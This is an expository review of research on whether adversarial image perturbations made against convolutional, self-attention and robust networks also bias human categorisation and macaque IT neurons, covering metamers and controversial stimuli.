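If the perturbations determine the answer in some trials and the rest are coin tosses, then the human score of 52% means they determined 4% of answers, and the network's score of 85.3% means they determined about 71%. By this estimate, the perturbations affected the network nearly 18 times as often as they affected people.

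A shift of two percentage points is too small to detect in any one person's answers. Someone would have to make about 2,400 such choices before 52% was clearly distinguishable from guessing, and each participant made only 96 across all four perturbation sizes. The study could detect the effect only because nearly 400 people took part. The effect's statistical reliability shows that the shift is not zero, but doesn't show that it is large.

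People and networks also agreed only loosely on which pictures had the strongest effect. Across pictures, the rank correlation between human bias and the bias of a network not used in the attack was 0.13, 0.29 and 0.18 in the three experiments. Noise explains some of this weakness, because each pair averaged only about 25 answers.

Some participants will have answered a few trials without looking properly, which pulls every score towards 50%. Veerabadran and colleagues consider this a minor factor and give more weight to differences between people and the attacked networks. People learn from a moving, three-dimensional world and use their eyes for much more than naming objects. Their brains also send information backwards and sideways between stages of vision, which most image classifiers do not. Networks with some of these properties tend to be more robust, but nobody has shown which of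 them protects people.

Forcing participants to choose helps reveal such a small effect. If they had a "cannot tell" button, those who saw no difference would press it, and their slight leanings would disappear from the data. Borji included that button because otherwise a lucky guess looks the same as recognition, which makes it the right design for measuring what people can identify.

*An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* shows how much the answer options matter. Its 26 volunteers could also answer that the two portraits were the same, so guessing would give 33% right answers rather than 50%. They performed at chance level with a perturbation budget of 4/255. Veerabadran and colleagues' participants had to pick a picture at the same budget.

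### Attention and convolution

Most of the networks in these experiments are convolutional. They slide small filters across the picture, so each response in the early layers depends on a small neighbourhood of pixels. A self-attention network divides the picture into patches and lets information pass between any two of them from the first layer. Its design comes from language processing and draws much less on the biology of vision.

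Veerabadran and colleagues trained convolutional and self-attention networks on the same photographs, with almost equal ImageNet accuracy (86.3% and 86.6%, respectively). They repeated Experiment 4 with perturbations from each. People gave the predicted answer 51.5% of the time for the convolutional perturbations and 52.5% for the self-attention ones. Both figures were reliably above 50%, but the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

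Experiment 5 directly compared perturbations made by convolutional networks with those made by self-attention networks. Each of 396 people saw two versions of the same photograph, one perturbed by each kind of network, at 16 levels, towards a class such as "cat", and chose the more cat-like version. They preferred the self-attention version by a margin of 10 to 13 percentage points.

The researchers suggest that self-attention networks, like people, rely more on shape than convolutional networks do. In a standard test in which an object's shape and texture conflict, the self-attention network classified images by shape 46.9% of the time, compared with 41.7% for the convolutional network. The self-attention perturbations also contained more edges. People tended to choose the version whose perturbation had stronger edges, though the rank correlation was only 0.16.

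That correlation could also arise if people simply preferred stronger edges, because they would then choose the self-attention version whether asked about "cat", "dog", "bird" or "bottle". Experiment 5 can't rule this out because it lacks the control that makes Experiment 4 persuasive, a second question about the same pair. The researchers found no difference in brightness or contrast between the two kinds of picture, but people could still have preferred the crisper edges. Asking which version of the cat-perturbed picture looked more like a bottle would have distinguished the two explanations.

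In the first comparison, two very different designs predicted human choices about equally well, so the overlap with people is unlikely to depend on a network's resemblance to the brain. Veerabadran and colleagues attribute the overlap to the photographs. They think people and networks both pick up "higher-order statistics", meaning regularities that involve many pixels together, such as the way outlines tend to continue, as opposed to average brightness or contrast.

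### Cats, or just something furry?

The experiments show that perturbations influence people's choices in a particular direction, but not that anyone recognised a cat. Participants never had to say what they saw. Someone who picked one omelette as more cat-like might have seen a cat, seen a slightly furrier omelette, or followed a hunch.

The second possibility is a serious one because every category pair in Experiment 4 set an animal against a manufactured object: sheep and chair, dog and bottle, cat and truck, and elephant and clock. A participant who noticed only that one omelette had a slightly softer, more irregular texture and the other had slightly straighter lines could have answered both questions as predicted, even if the perturbation contained nothing specific to cats or trucks.

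The 2018 experiment gives stronger evidence on this point because its categories were much more alike. A preference for animal-like texture wouldn't help people distinguish an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" from one perturbed towards "cat". But those perturbations were 20 times as large as the smallest ones from 2023. So people respond to something fairly specific at 40 levels, while at 2 levels they may only be distinguishing animals from objects.

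Elsayed and colleagues looked informally at how their perturbations worked. Some broke up the outlines of objects, while others strengthened the outlines or changed the texture. Many exploited dark areas, where a change of a given size is easier to see. Dujmović and colleagues see the 2018 result as another case of people using superficial features to choose between a few options, and stress how small the effect was compared with the effect on networks.

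I think "superficial" is a little too dismissive of these features. People normally use fur and outlines, among other things, to recognise a cat, and responding to them is not an artefact of the experiment. The description is fair if it means that the features are far from enough to identify the animal.

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 address related questions rather than repeating this one. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) describes images generated on the border between two of a network's categories, such as bird and monkey. People took longer over the images they disagreed on more. Tuning networks on people's answers improved predictions for the group by about 4 points, and tuning them on one person's answers added about 2 points for that person. The researchers then used the tuned networks to make images intended to steer particular individuals. This form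 of influence uses images built to be ambiguous, not clear photographs with a faint perturbation.

In *Probing Human-Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images* (2026), 40 people judged images that blended a duck with a rabbit or an elephant with a rabbit, again without an adversarial attack. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) returns to forced choices between two categories, with 64 people and 1,008 images, but it studies how well different networks match people. Other researchers have changed people's answers far more by attacking robust networks and allowing larger perturbations.

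### Could it matter outside the laboratory?

Veerabadran and colleagues warn that a weak effect on each person could add up over a population, and that a program can produce adversarial images automatically. Elsayed and colleagues had already suggested that someone could alter a politician's photograph to make the face look more or less trustworthy. *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024) presents the findings to a general audience.

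None of these studies tested trustworthiness or similar impressions. The unlimited-viewing result also depends on people comparing two copies of the same photograph with no other basis for choosing, which seldom happens in life. A voter looking at one photograph has a face, a name and a party to go on. The shift might then be smaller than two points, or absent, and finding out would take a very large experiment.

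### Are the features that sway people brittle?

Adversarial perturbations could sway people who use only robust features, because a small perturbation changes those features slightly too. The perturbations were within or near the usual budgets and reversed the answers of standard networks, but this does not show that people use non-robust features, even to a lesser degree than networks do. For example, Engstrom and colleagues' robust feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. If an attacker can move it by only 0.1, one version of a dog photograph can have a value of −0.9 and another −1.1. Anyone asked to pick the more cat-like dog should choose the first, using a feature that no attack within the budget could reverse.

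In ordinary viewing, the dog would affect people's judgement far more than a difference of 0.2. In these experiments, both images show the same dog, so people can only judge by the small difference. This makes a weak influence measurable, but it also makes it hard to tell which kind of feature is responsible.

A perturbation that affects standard networks but not robust ones would help separate the influence of non-robust features on people from that of robust features. Park and colleagues came close with a universal perturbation that contains faint bird shapes and had no effect on a robust network at any strength they tried. If people shown this pattern at normal contrast chose "bird" more often than people did for the same pattern with its patches scrambled, the influence would be hard to attribute to the features that the robust network uses. Nakkiran's perturbations, which fool one network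 but not near-copies of it, would be a useful comparison because they should have no effect on people.

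## Do robust networks categorise images as people do?

Adversarial training makes a network ignore many patterns that people barely notice. If those patterns were the only difference between networks and people, a robust network should categorise images as people do. Robust networks are closer to people than standard networks are on several tests, and attacks on them can change what people report seeing. But they still categorise many images differently from people, even when people agree with each other about those images.

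### Gradients that follow edges

The gradient of a network's loss shows how a slight change in each pixel value would affect the loss. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) displayed these gradients as pictures. The gradients of standard networks looked like noise, while those of robust networks followed visible features such as edges. Tsipras and colleagues also attacked both kinds of network with budgets much larger than those used in training. Attacks on robust networks often produced pictures that looked like another class, while attacks on standard networks produced noisy versions of the original.

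Tsipras and colleagues expected robust networks to be "more aligned with human vision" because small pixel changes don't alter how people categorise an image, and adversarial training makes networks similarly insensitive to them. But sharing this insensitivity doesn't guarantee that a network weighs everything else in an image as people do.

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found the same effect in classifiers made robust by randomised smoothing instead of adversarial training. Randomised smoothing combines a classifier's answers to many noisy copies of an image. But the evidence was visual, and Tsipras and colleagues called their experiments exploratory. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review, noted that claims about robust networks and human vision still rested mostly on visualisations.

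*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) replaced visual inspection with a measurement, using LPIPS to compare each network's gradients with an estimate of the direction in which an image becomes more probable under the distribution of natural images. The similarity rose with robustness, peaked at an intermediate level and then fell. LPIPS is only a stand-in for human judgement, but the decline fits Tramèr and colleagues' finding that training against large perturbations makes networks insensitive to changes that matter.

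### Images that a network cannot tell apart

Gradients show which changes a network responds to. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, studied the changes that it ignores:

1. Run a photograph through a network and record the responses at one layer.
2. Start from random noise and change its pixels, step by step, until they produce nearly the same responses.
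3. Check that the network gives the new image the same label as the photograph.
4. Show the new image to people and ask which of 16 categories it belongs to.

The new image is called a model metamer, after the term in colour science for physically different lights that look identical. If a network discards only information that people don't need to recognise the object, they should be able to name it in the network's metamers.

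For all ten standard networks in the main tests, people's accuracy at categorising the metamers fell from layer to layer and was close to guessing by the last layers. Many metamers from late layers looked like noise. People also struggled with metamers from networks trained without labels and from networks trained to depend less on texture. Salvatore and colleagues found something similar when they started from noise and searched for images that CLIP would match to a description. The images for "a photo of a bedroom" looked like noise, as did those for a string of random letters.

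Adversarial training made the metamers easier to recognise, but training on random perturbations of the same size did not. People still recognised late-layer metamers less well than photographs for every network Feather and colleagues tested. The multiple-choice format also makes the networks seem more like people than they are, because people can sometimes pick the right one of 16 options for a badly distorted image.

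Metamers from more robust networks weren't reliably easier for people to recognise. Across 26 networks, robustness correlated at 0.73 with how recognisable the last layer's metamers were, but most of this correlation came from the gap between adversarially trained networks and the rest. In a separate set of 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and could have been due to chance. Feather and colleagues also compared two networks whose robustness came from their design. One smoothed its responses before discarding some of them, and the other had a front stage modelled on the brain's primary visual cortex. The two were about equally robust, but people found the smoothing network's metamers much easier to recognise.

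A robust network can have metamers that people don't recognise, because adversarial training only penalises the network for changing its label on images near a photograph. The network can still give the same label to images far from the photograph, including ones that look like noise.

Much of what each network ignored was peculiar to that network. When people couldn't recognise a network's metamers, other networks usually couldn't classify them correctly either, though they did better when the metamers came from an adversarially trained network. Individual people might have similar quirks, but nobody can make metamers for a person without access to the responses inside their brain. Feather and colleagues doubt that people have such quirks, because changes in training and design removed some of them from networks. But showing that a recognition system can have fewer quirks isn't evidence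 that the brain has few.

*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) also compared images that networks treat as equivalent, which it found with a gradient-free search. When the search changed an image's pixels or early-layer responses as much as possible while preserving a later unit's response, people recognised the resulting images better for a robust network than for a standard one.

### Nearby images that change people's answers

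Metamers start as noise and can be changed by any amount. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) instead started with photographs and limited how much they could be perturbed.

The experiment used four versions of ResNet-50, a common type of network. One was trained normally, and the other three were trained to resist perturbations with a 2-norm of at most 1, 3 or 10. Each photograph showed a dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab or insect. Some perturbations were designed to make the network choose any wrong category, and others to make it choose a specific wrong one.

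The 119 online participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds and then picked one of nine buttons, with no time limit. The researchers used easy trials with circles and triangles to estimate how often each person answered at random, and corrected the results accordingly.

With a 2-norm budget of 30, perturbations from the network trained at 3 made people abandon the original category in about 90% of their answers. Perturbations from the standard network had very little effect at the same budget. (The biases that Veerabadran and colleagues found with standard networks were a few percentage points, and people were comparing two copies of one picture.)

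Damage to the picture cannot fully explain why people abandon the original category after an attack. When targeted attacks had a budget of 30, people chose the target category 60% of the time, compared with about 11% expected from guessing. Blending in part of a real photograph from the target category, up to the same norm, did not produce this effect.

The attacks worked almost as well on other starting pictures. People chose the target in 51% of answers for photographs of the same nine categories from a different source, and in 55% for assorted pictures from the internet and social media. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference to how often the attacks disrupted people's answers, so brief viewing doesn't explain the result.

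As with the gradients, an intermediate level of robustness worked best. The network trained at 1 was much less effective than the one trained at 3. Training at 10 gave about the same result as training at 3 on targeted attacks, but disrupted people's answers less for a given budget.

Gaziv and colleagues also tested the perturbations on a second robust network, trained in the same way from a different random starting point. The perturbations needed roughly twice the norm to cause as many errors in people as in that network. By this measure, adversarial training had closed most but not all of the gap between people and the network.

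### How small is a norm of 30?

Gaziv and colleagues' experiment shows that how people categorise a changed image depends on the direction of the change as well as its size. Random noise with a 2-norm of 30 leaves people's categories intact, but other changes no larger than that can alter them. Many researchers had assumed that no change of that size would.

If a perturbation has given an image of a dog recognisable features of a bird, "bird" may be the best label, so it would be odd to call the new answers mistakes. A network that still answered "dog" would then be too invariant, like the robust networks that Tramèr and colleagues tested on handwritten digits.

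It is less clear whether it affects commonly used budgets. The table gives context for 30 in images of 224 by 224 pixels with values between 0 and 1.

| 2-norm | What it corresponds to |
|---|---|
| 3 | A common training budget for robust ImageNet networks |
| 6.1 | The most that an ∞-norm budget of 4/255 allows |
| 9 | Gaziv and colleagues' estimate of where people chose the target in 10% of answers |
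| 30 | The budget for the 60% and 90% results |
| 130 | The typical distance between two ImageNet photographs |
| 388 | The distance from an all-black picture to an all-white one |

Gaziv and colleagues call a 2-norm of 30 low because it is small compared with the distance between two photographs. But it is ten times the budget used to train their best network, and it typically changes each value by about 20 levels out of 255. Their results therefore don't show that people often change their answers within the standard ImageNet budget. The best evidence that people change their answers within a standard budget is still the invalid CIFAR-10 pictures that Bartoldson and colleagues found.

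### Steering neurons in monkeys

Experiments on macaques test the same idea in the brain. The inferior temporal cortex (IT) is the last stage of the pathway primates use to recognise objects. Researchers record from it with electrodes, each of which typically picks up several neurons at one site.

In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) attacked 21 of these sites. They fitted a robust network to the recordings, used it to design perturbations, showed the perturbed pictures to a monkey and refitted the network. They repeated this over six days. To compare neurons with network units, they divided each change in response by the standard deviation of that site's or unit's responses to ordinary pictures.

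The neurons were about ten times less sensitive than the units of a standard network, but slightly more sensitive than those of two robust networks. The neurons may be even more sensitive than measured, because the researchers had to attack them through an imperfect model, whereas they could attack the networks directly.

Even the sites' preferences for certain categories were fragile. A perturbation with an average 2-norm of about 4 made a site respond to a picture from its least preferred category as strongly as to one from its most preferred. At a norm of 10, responses reached 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for the most preferred category. The altered pictures usually didn't look like that category, so these neurons' responses can change a great deal without a matching change in what the picture seems to show.

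*Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues, 2025) tried to control several neural sites at once in three monkeys. It used a robust network to find image perturbations that would raise activity at chosen sites without changing it at the other recorded sites. The average shift in the intended direction was 2.7 times the normal spread of responses and about 2.6 times the size of the side effects. The network predicted larger shifts and smaller side effects than the monkeys showed.

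The researchers could barely see the perturbations, and they suggest that many different states of IT may correspond to much the same experience. They did not test what either the monkeys or people saw. Controlling neurons is therefore weaker evidence about how people categorise images than the 60% result from 2023, which came from people's own answers.

Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, compared a robust network's control over neurons with a standard network's, which neither of the previous experiments did. They used a standard and a robust ResNet-50 that predicted face-responsive sites' reactions to ordinary pictures about equally well. They used each network to make series of images that should raise or lower a site's activity in steps, and correlated the intended activity with the actual activity.

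| | Robust network | Standard network |
|---|---|---|
| First monkey | 0.855 | 0.470 |
| Second monkey | 0.711 | 0.308 |

*Average correlation over five sites in each monkey.*

Prince and colleagues also made images for which one network predicted high activity and the other low activity. Only the robust network's predictions correlated positively with the recordings. *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium* (2025), a conference abstract, extends the comparison to more networks and reports that two adversarially trained designs consistently steered neurons as intended.

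Another abstract, *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, suggests a likely reason. Networks that fail to control neurons tend to produce very fine patterns, which affect the neurons less. Some of these networks can still predict which images made by other networks will control the neurons. They evidently have some of the right features, but an attack that follows their gradients mostly changes other, finer ones.

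McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) used computer simulations to reach a similar conclusion about people. They fitted standard and robust networks to existing brain scans of four people, then altered pictures to change the brain responses that the networks predicted. Alterations made using standard networks seldom changed the predictions of other networks, while those made using robust networks did so more consistently and looked more meaningful.

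McNeal and Ratan Murty assumed that a good model's predictions should barely change when a picture is altered imperceptibly, but they did not check this with new scans. Recordings by Guo and colleagues cast doubt on the assumption, since monkey neurons responded to changes with a 2-norm as small as 1. However, scans average over far more neurons than these recordings do, so the assumption and the recordings might still be compatible.

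Not all studies of monkeys point to agreement between brains and networks. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* compared how monkey brains and networks, including robust ones, separate eight categories, image by image. The two monkeys' brains were highly consistent with each other, but the networks diverged from them. The study used ordinary test images rather than trying to steer neurons, so it came closer to measuring agreement about categories.

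### Images that split robust networks

If robust networks drew the boundaries between categories where people do, they would rarely classify the same image differently. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) looked for images that these networks do classify differently, known as controversial stimuli.

They chose four robust ImageNet networks, all trained with an ∞-norm budget of 4/255, and eight categories: two kinds of animal-sized wildlife (a bird and a frog), golden retrievers, lions, container ships, garbage trucks, racing cars and military planes. For each pair of networks and each pair of categories A and B, a program searched for an image x that maximised:

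log(first network's probability of A for x) + log(second network's probability of B for x)

The sum is high only when each network is confident in its own answer. The program adjusted the inputs of BigGAN, an image generator trained on photographs, instead of editing pixels, so that the images would contain object-like forms. Eight attempts per combination produced 991 of the 1,008 images the researchers wanted, and further attempts produced the rest.

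Sixty people, not counting four excluded for careless answers, each judged 168 of the images. For each one, they chose between the two networks' answers and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. Ten people judged each image.

| Who predicts a person's answer | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Each of the four networks, on images made to split it from another | 48.6–51.3% |
| The same four, on images made with the other three | 64.6–72.0% |
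| 17 other robust networks, on all the images | 60.7–73.2%, average 67.3% |
| One other person | 81.3% |
| The majority of the other nine people | about 86% |

The four scores in the first row had to average 50%, whatever people answered. The two networks behind each image give opposite answers, and a person has to choose one of them, so exactly one network matches. Each network was used for the same number of images, which fixes the average at 50%. This would be true even if all four networks agreed with people about nearly every image and the search had found their rare mistakes.

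The networks' individual scores could still have differed. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one network's predictions, that network scored between 85% and 88%, so the other three would have to average about 38%. The first row therefore shows that none of the four networks was much closer to people than the others, and that none matched people well on these images.

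The same arithmetic limits what can be concluded from two further results that Reznik and colleagues stress. The networks scored about 50% on images that all ten people classified alike, and about 50% on answers that people said they were certain of. The average had to be 50% in these subsets too, but the subsets do show that the networks' errors weren't confined to ambiguous images.

The 17 other networks are better evidence, because nobody used them to make or select the images, and nothing forced their scores towards 50%. They agreed with a typical person 67.3% of the time, 14 percentage points less than another person did. They agreed with each other only 67.2% of the time, so they don't seem to share an alternative way of categorising the images.

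Their scores probably still exaggerate how often robust networks and people disagree in general. The search selected images hard for robust networks, and several of the 17 resemble the four in design. A network would rarely confuse a lion with a garbage truck in ordinary photographs. Nobody selected images hard for people, because no comparable method can search a person's brain.

The experiment also included no standard network, so it can't show whether adversarial training brought these networks closer to people. Earlier work suggests that it does. In 2020 Golan and colleagues made small images that robust and standard networks classified differently, and people tended to agree with the robust ones. When they made images that two robust networks classified differently, people often couldn't recognise anything in them, which is why Reznik and colleagues used a generator.

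These networks may differ from people because they aren't robust enough. The four classified only 42% to 62% of photographs correctly under a strong set of attacks, so they presumably still use some brittle features. But among the 17, the more robust networks did not categorise images detectably more like people. With so few networks, all fairly similar in robustness, a moderate relationship could have been missed.

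### Control without agreement

A robust network can thus help researchers change people's answers to many images even though its own answers differ from people's on many others. To see how, let x be the list of numbers that makes up an image. Suppose people answer "bird" when u · x is positive, and a network answers "bird" when w · x is positive. Here u and w are lists of weights, each with a 2-norm of 1, and the angle between them is 60 degrees.

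If an attacker moves the image a distance ε along w, the network's score rises by ε and people's by ε × cos 60° = ε/2. The attack therefore pushes people towards "bird" as well, though raising their score by ε takes a norm of 2ε. Yet if images are spread evenly in every direction, people and the network classify 60/180, or a third, of them differently.

A second network could have weights that are also 60 degrees from u but at right angles to w. Attacks on either network would sway people, but the two networks would disagree on half of all images. On each of those images, one of them would disagree with people.

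These figures resemble the experimental ones only by coincidence. Real categories don't have flat boundaries, and Reznik and colleagues' images weren't a random sample. The example only shows that control requires the network's features to overlap with the ones people use, and that a partial overlap is enough.

The two searches also favour different images. Gaziv and colleagues looked for a small change that would make one robust network confident, and adding features that people and most robust networks share is a reliable way to do that. Reznik and colleagues rewarded images that two robust networks classified differently, so their search had to avoid any feature that would lead both networks to the same category. This probably excluded many features that would lead people to that category too.

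A generated image that is part lion and part truck may be far from every training photograph, so adversarial training gives a network no direct guidance about such images. Reznik and colleagues suggest trying classifiers that learn what the images in each category look like, instead of only how to tell the categories apart. In Golan and colleagues' tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, classifiers of this kind predicted people's answers better than ordinary ones did, but no one yet knows whether their category boundaries would match people's on ImageNet.
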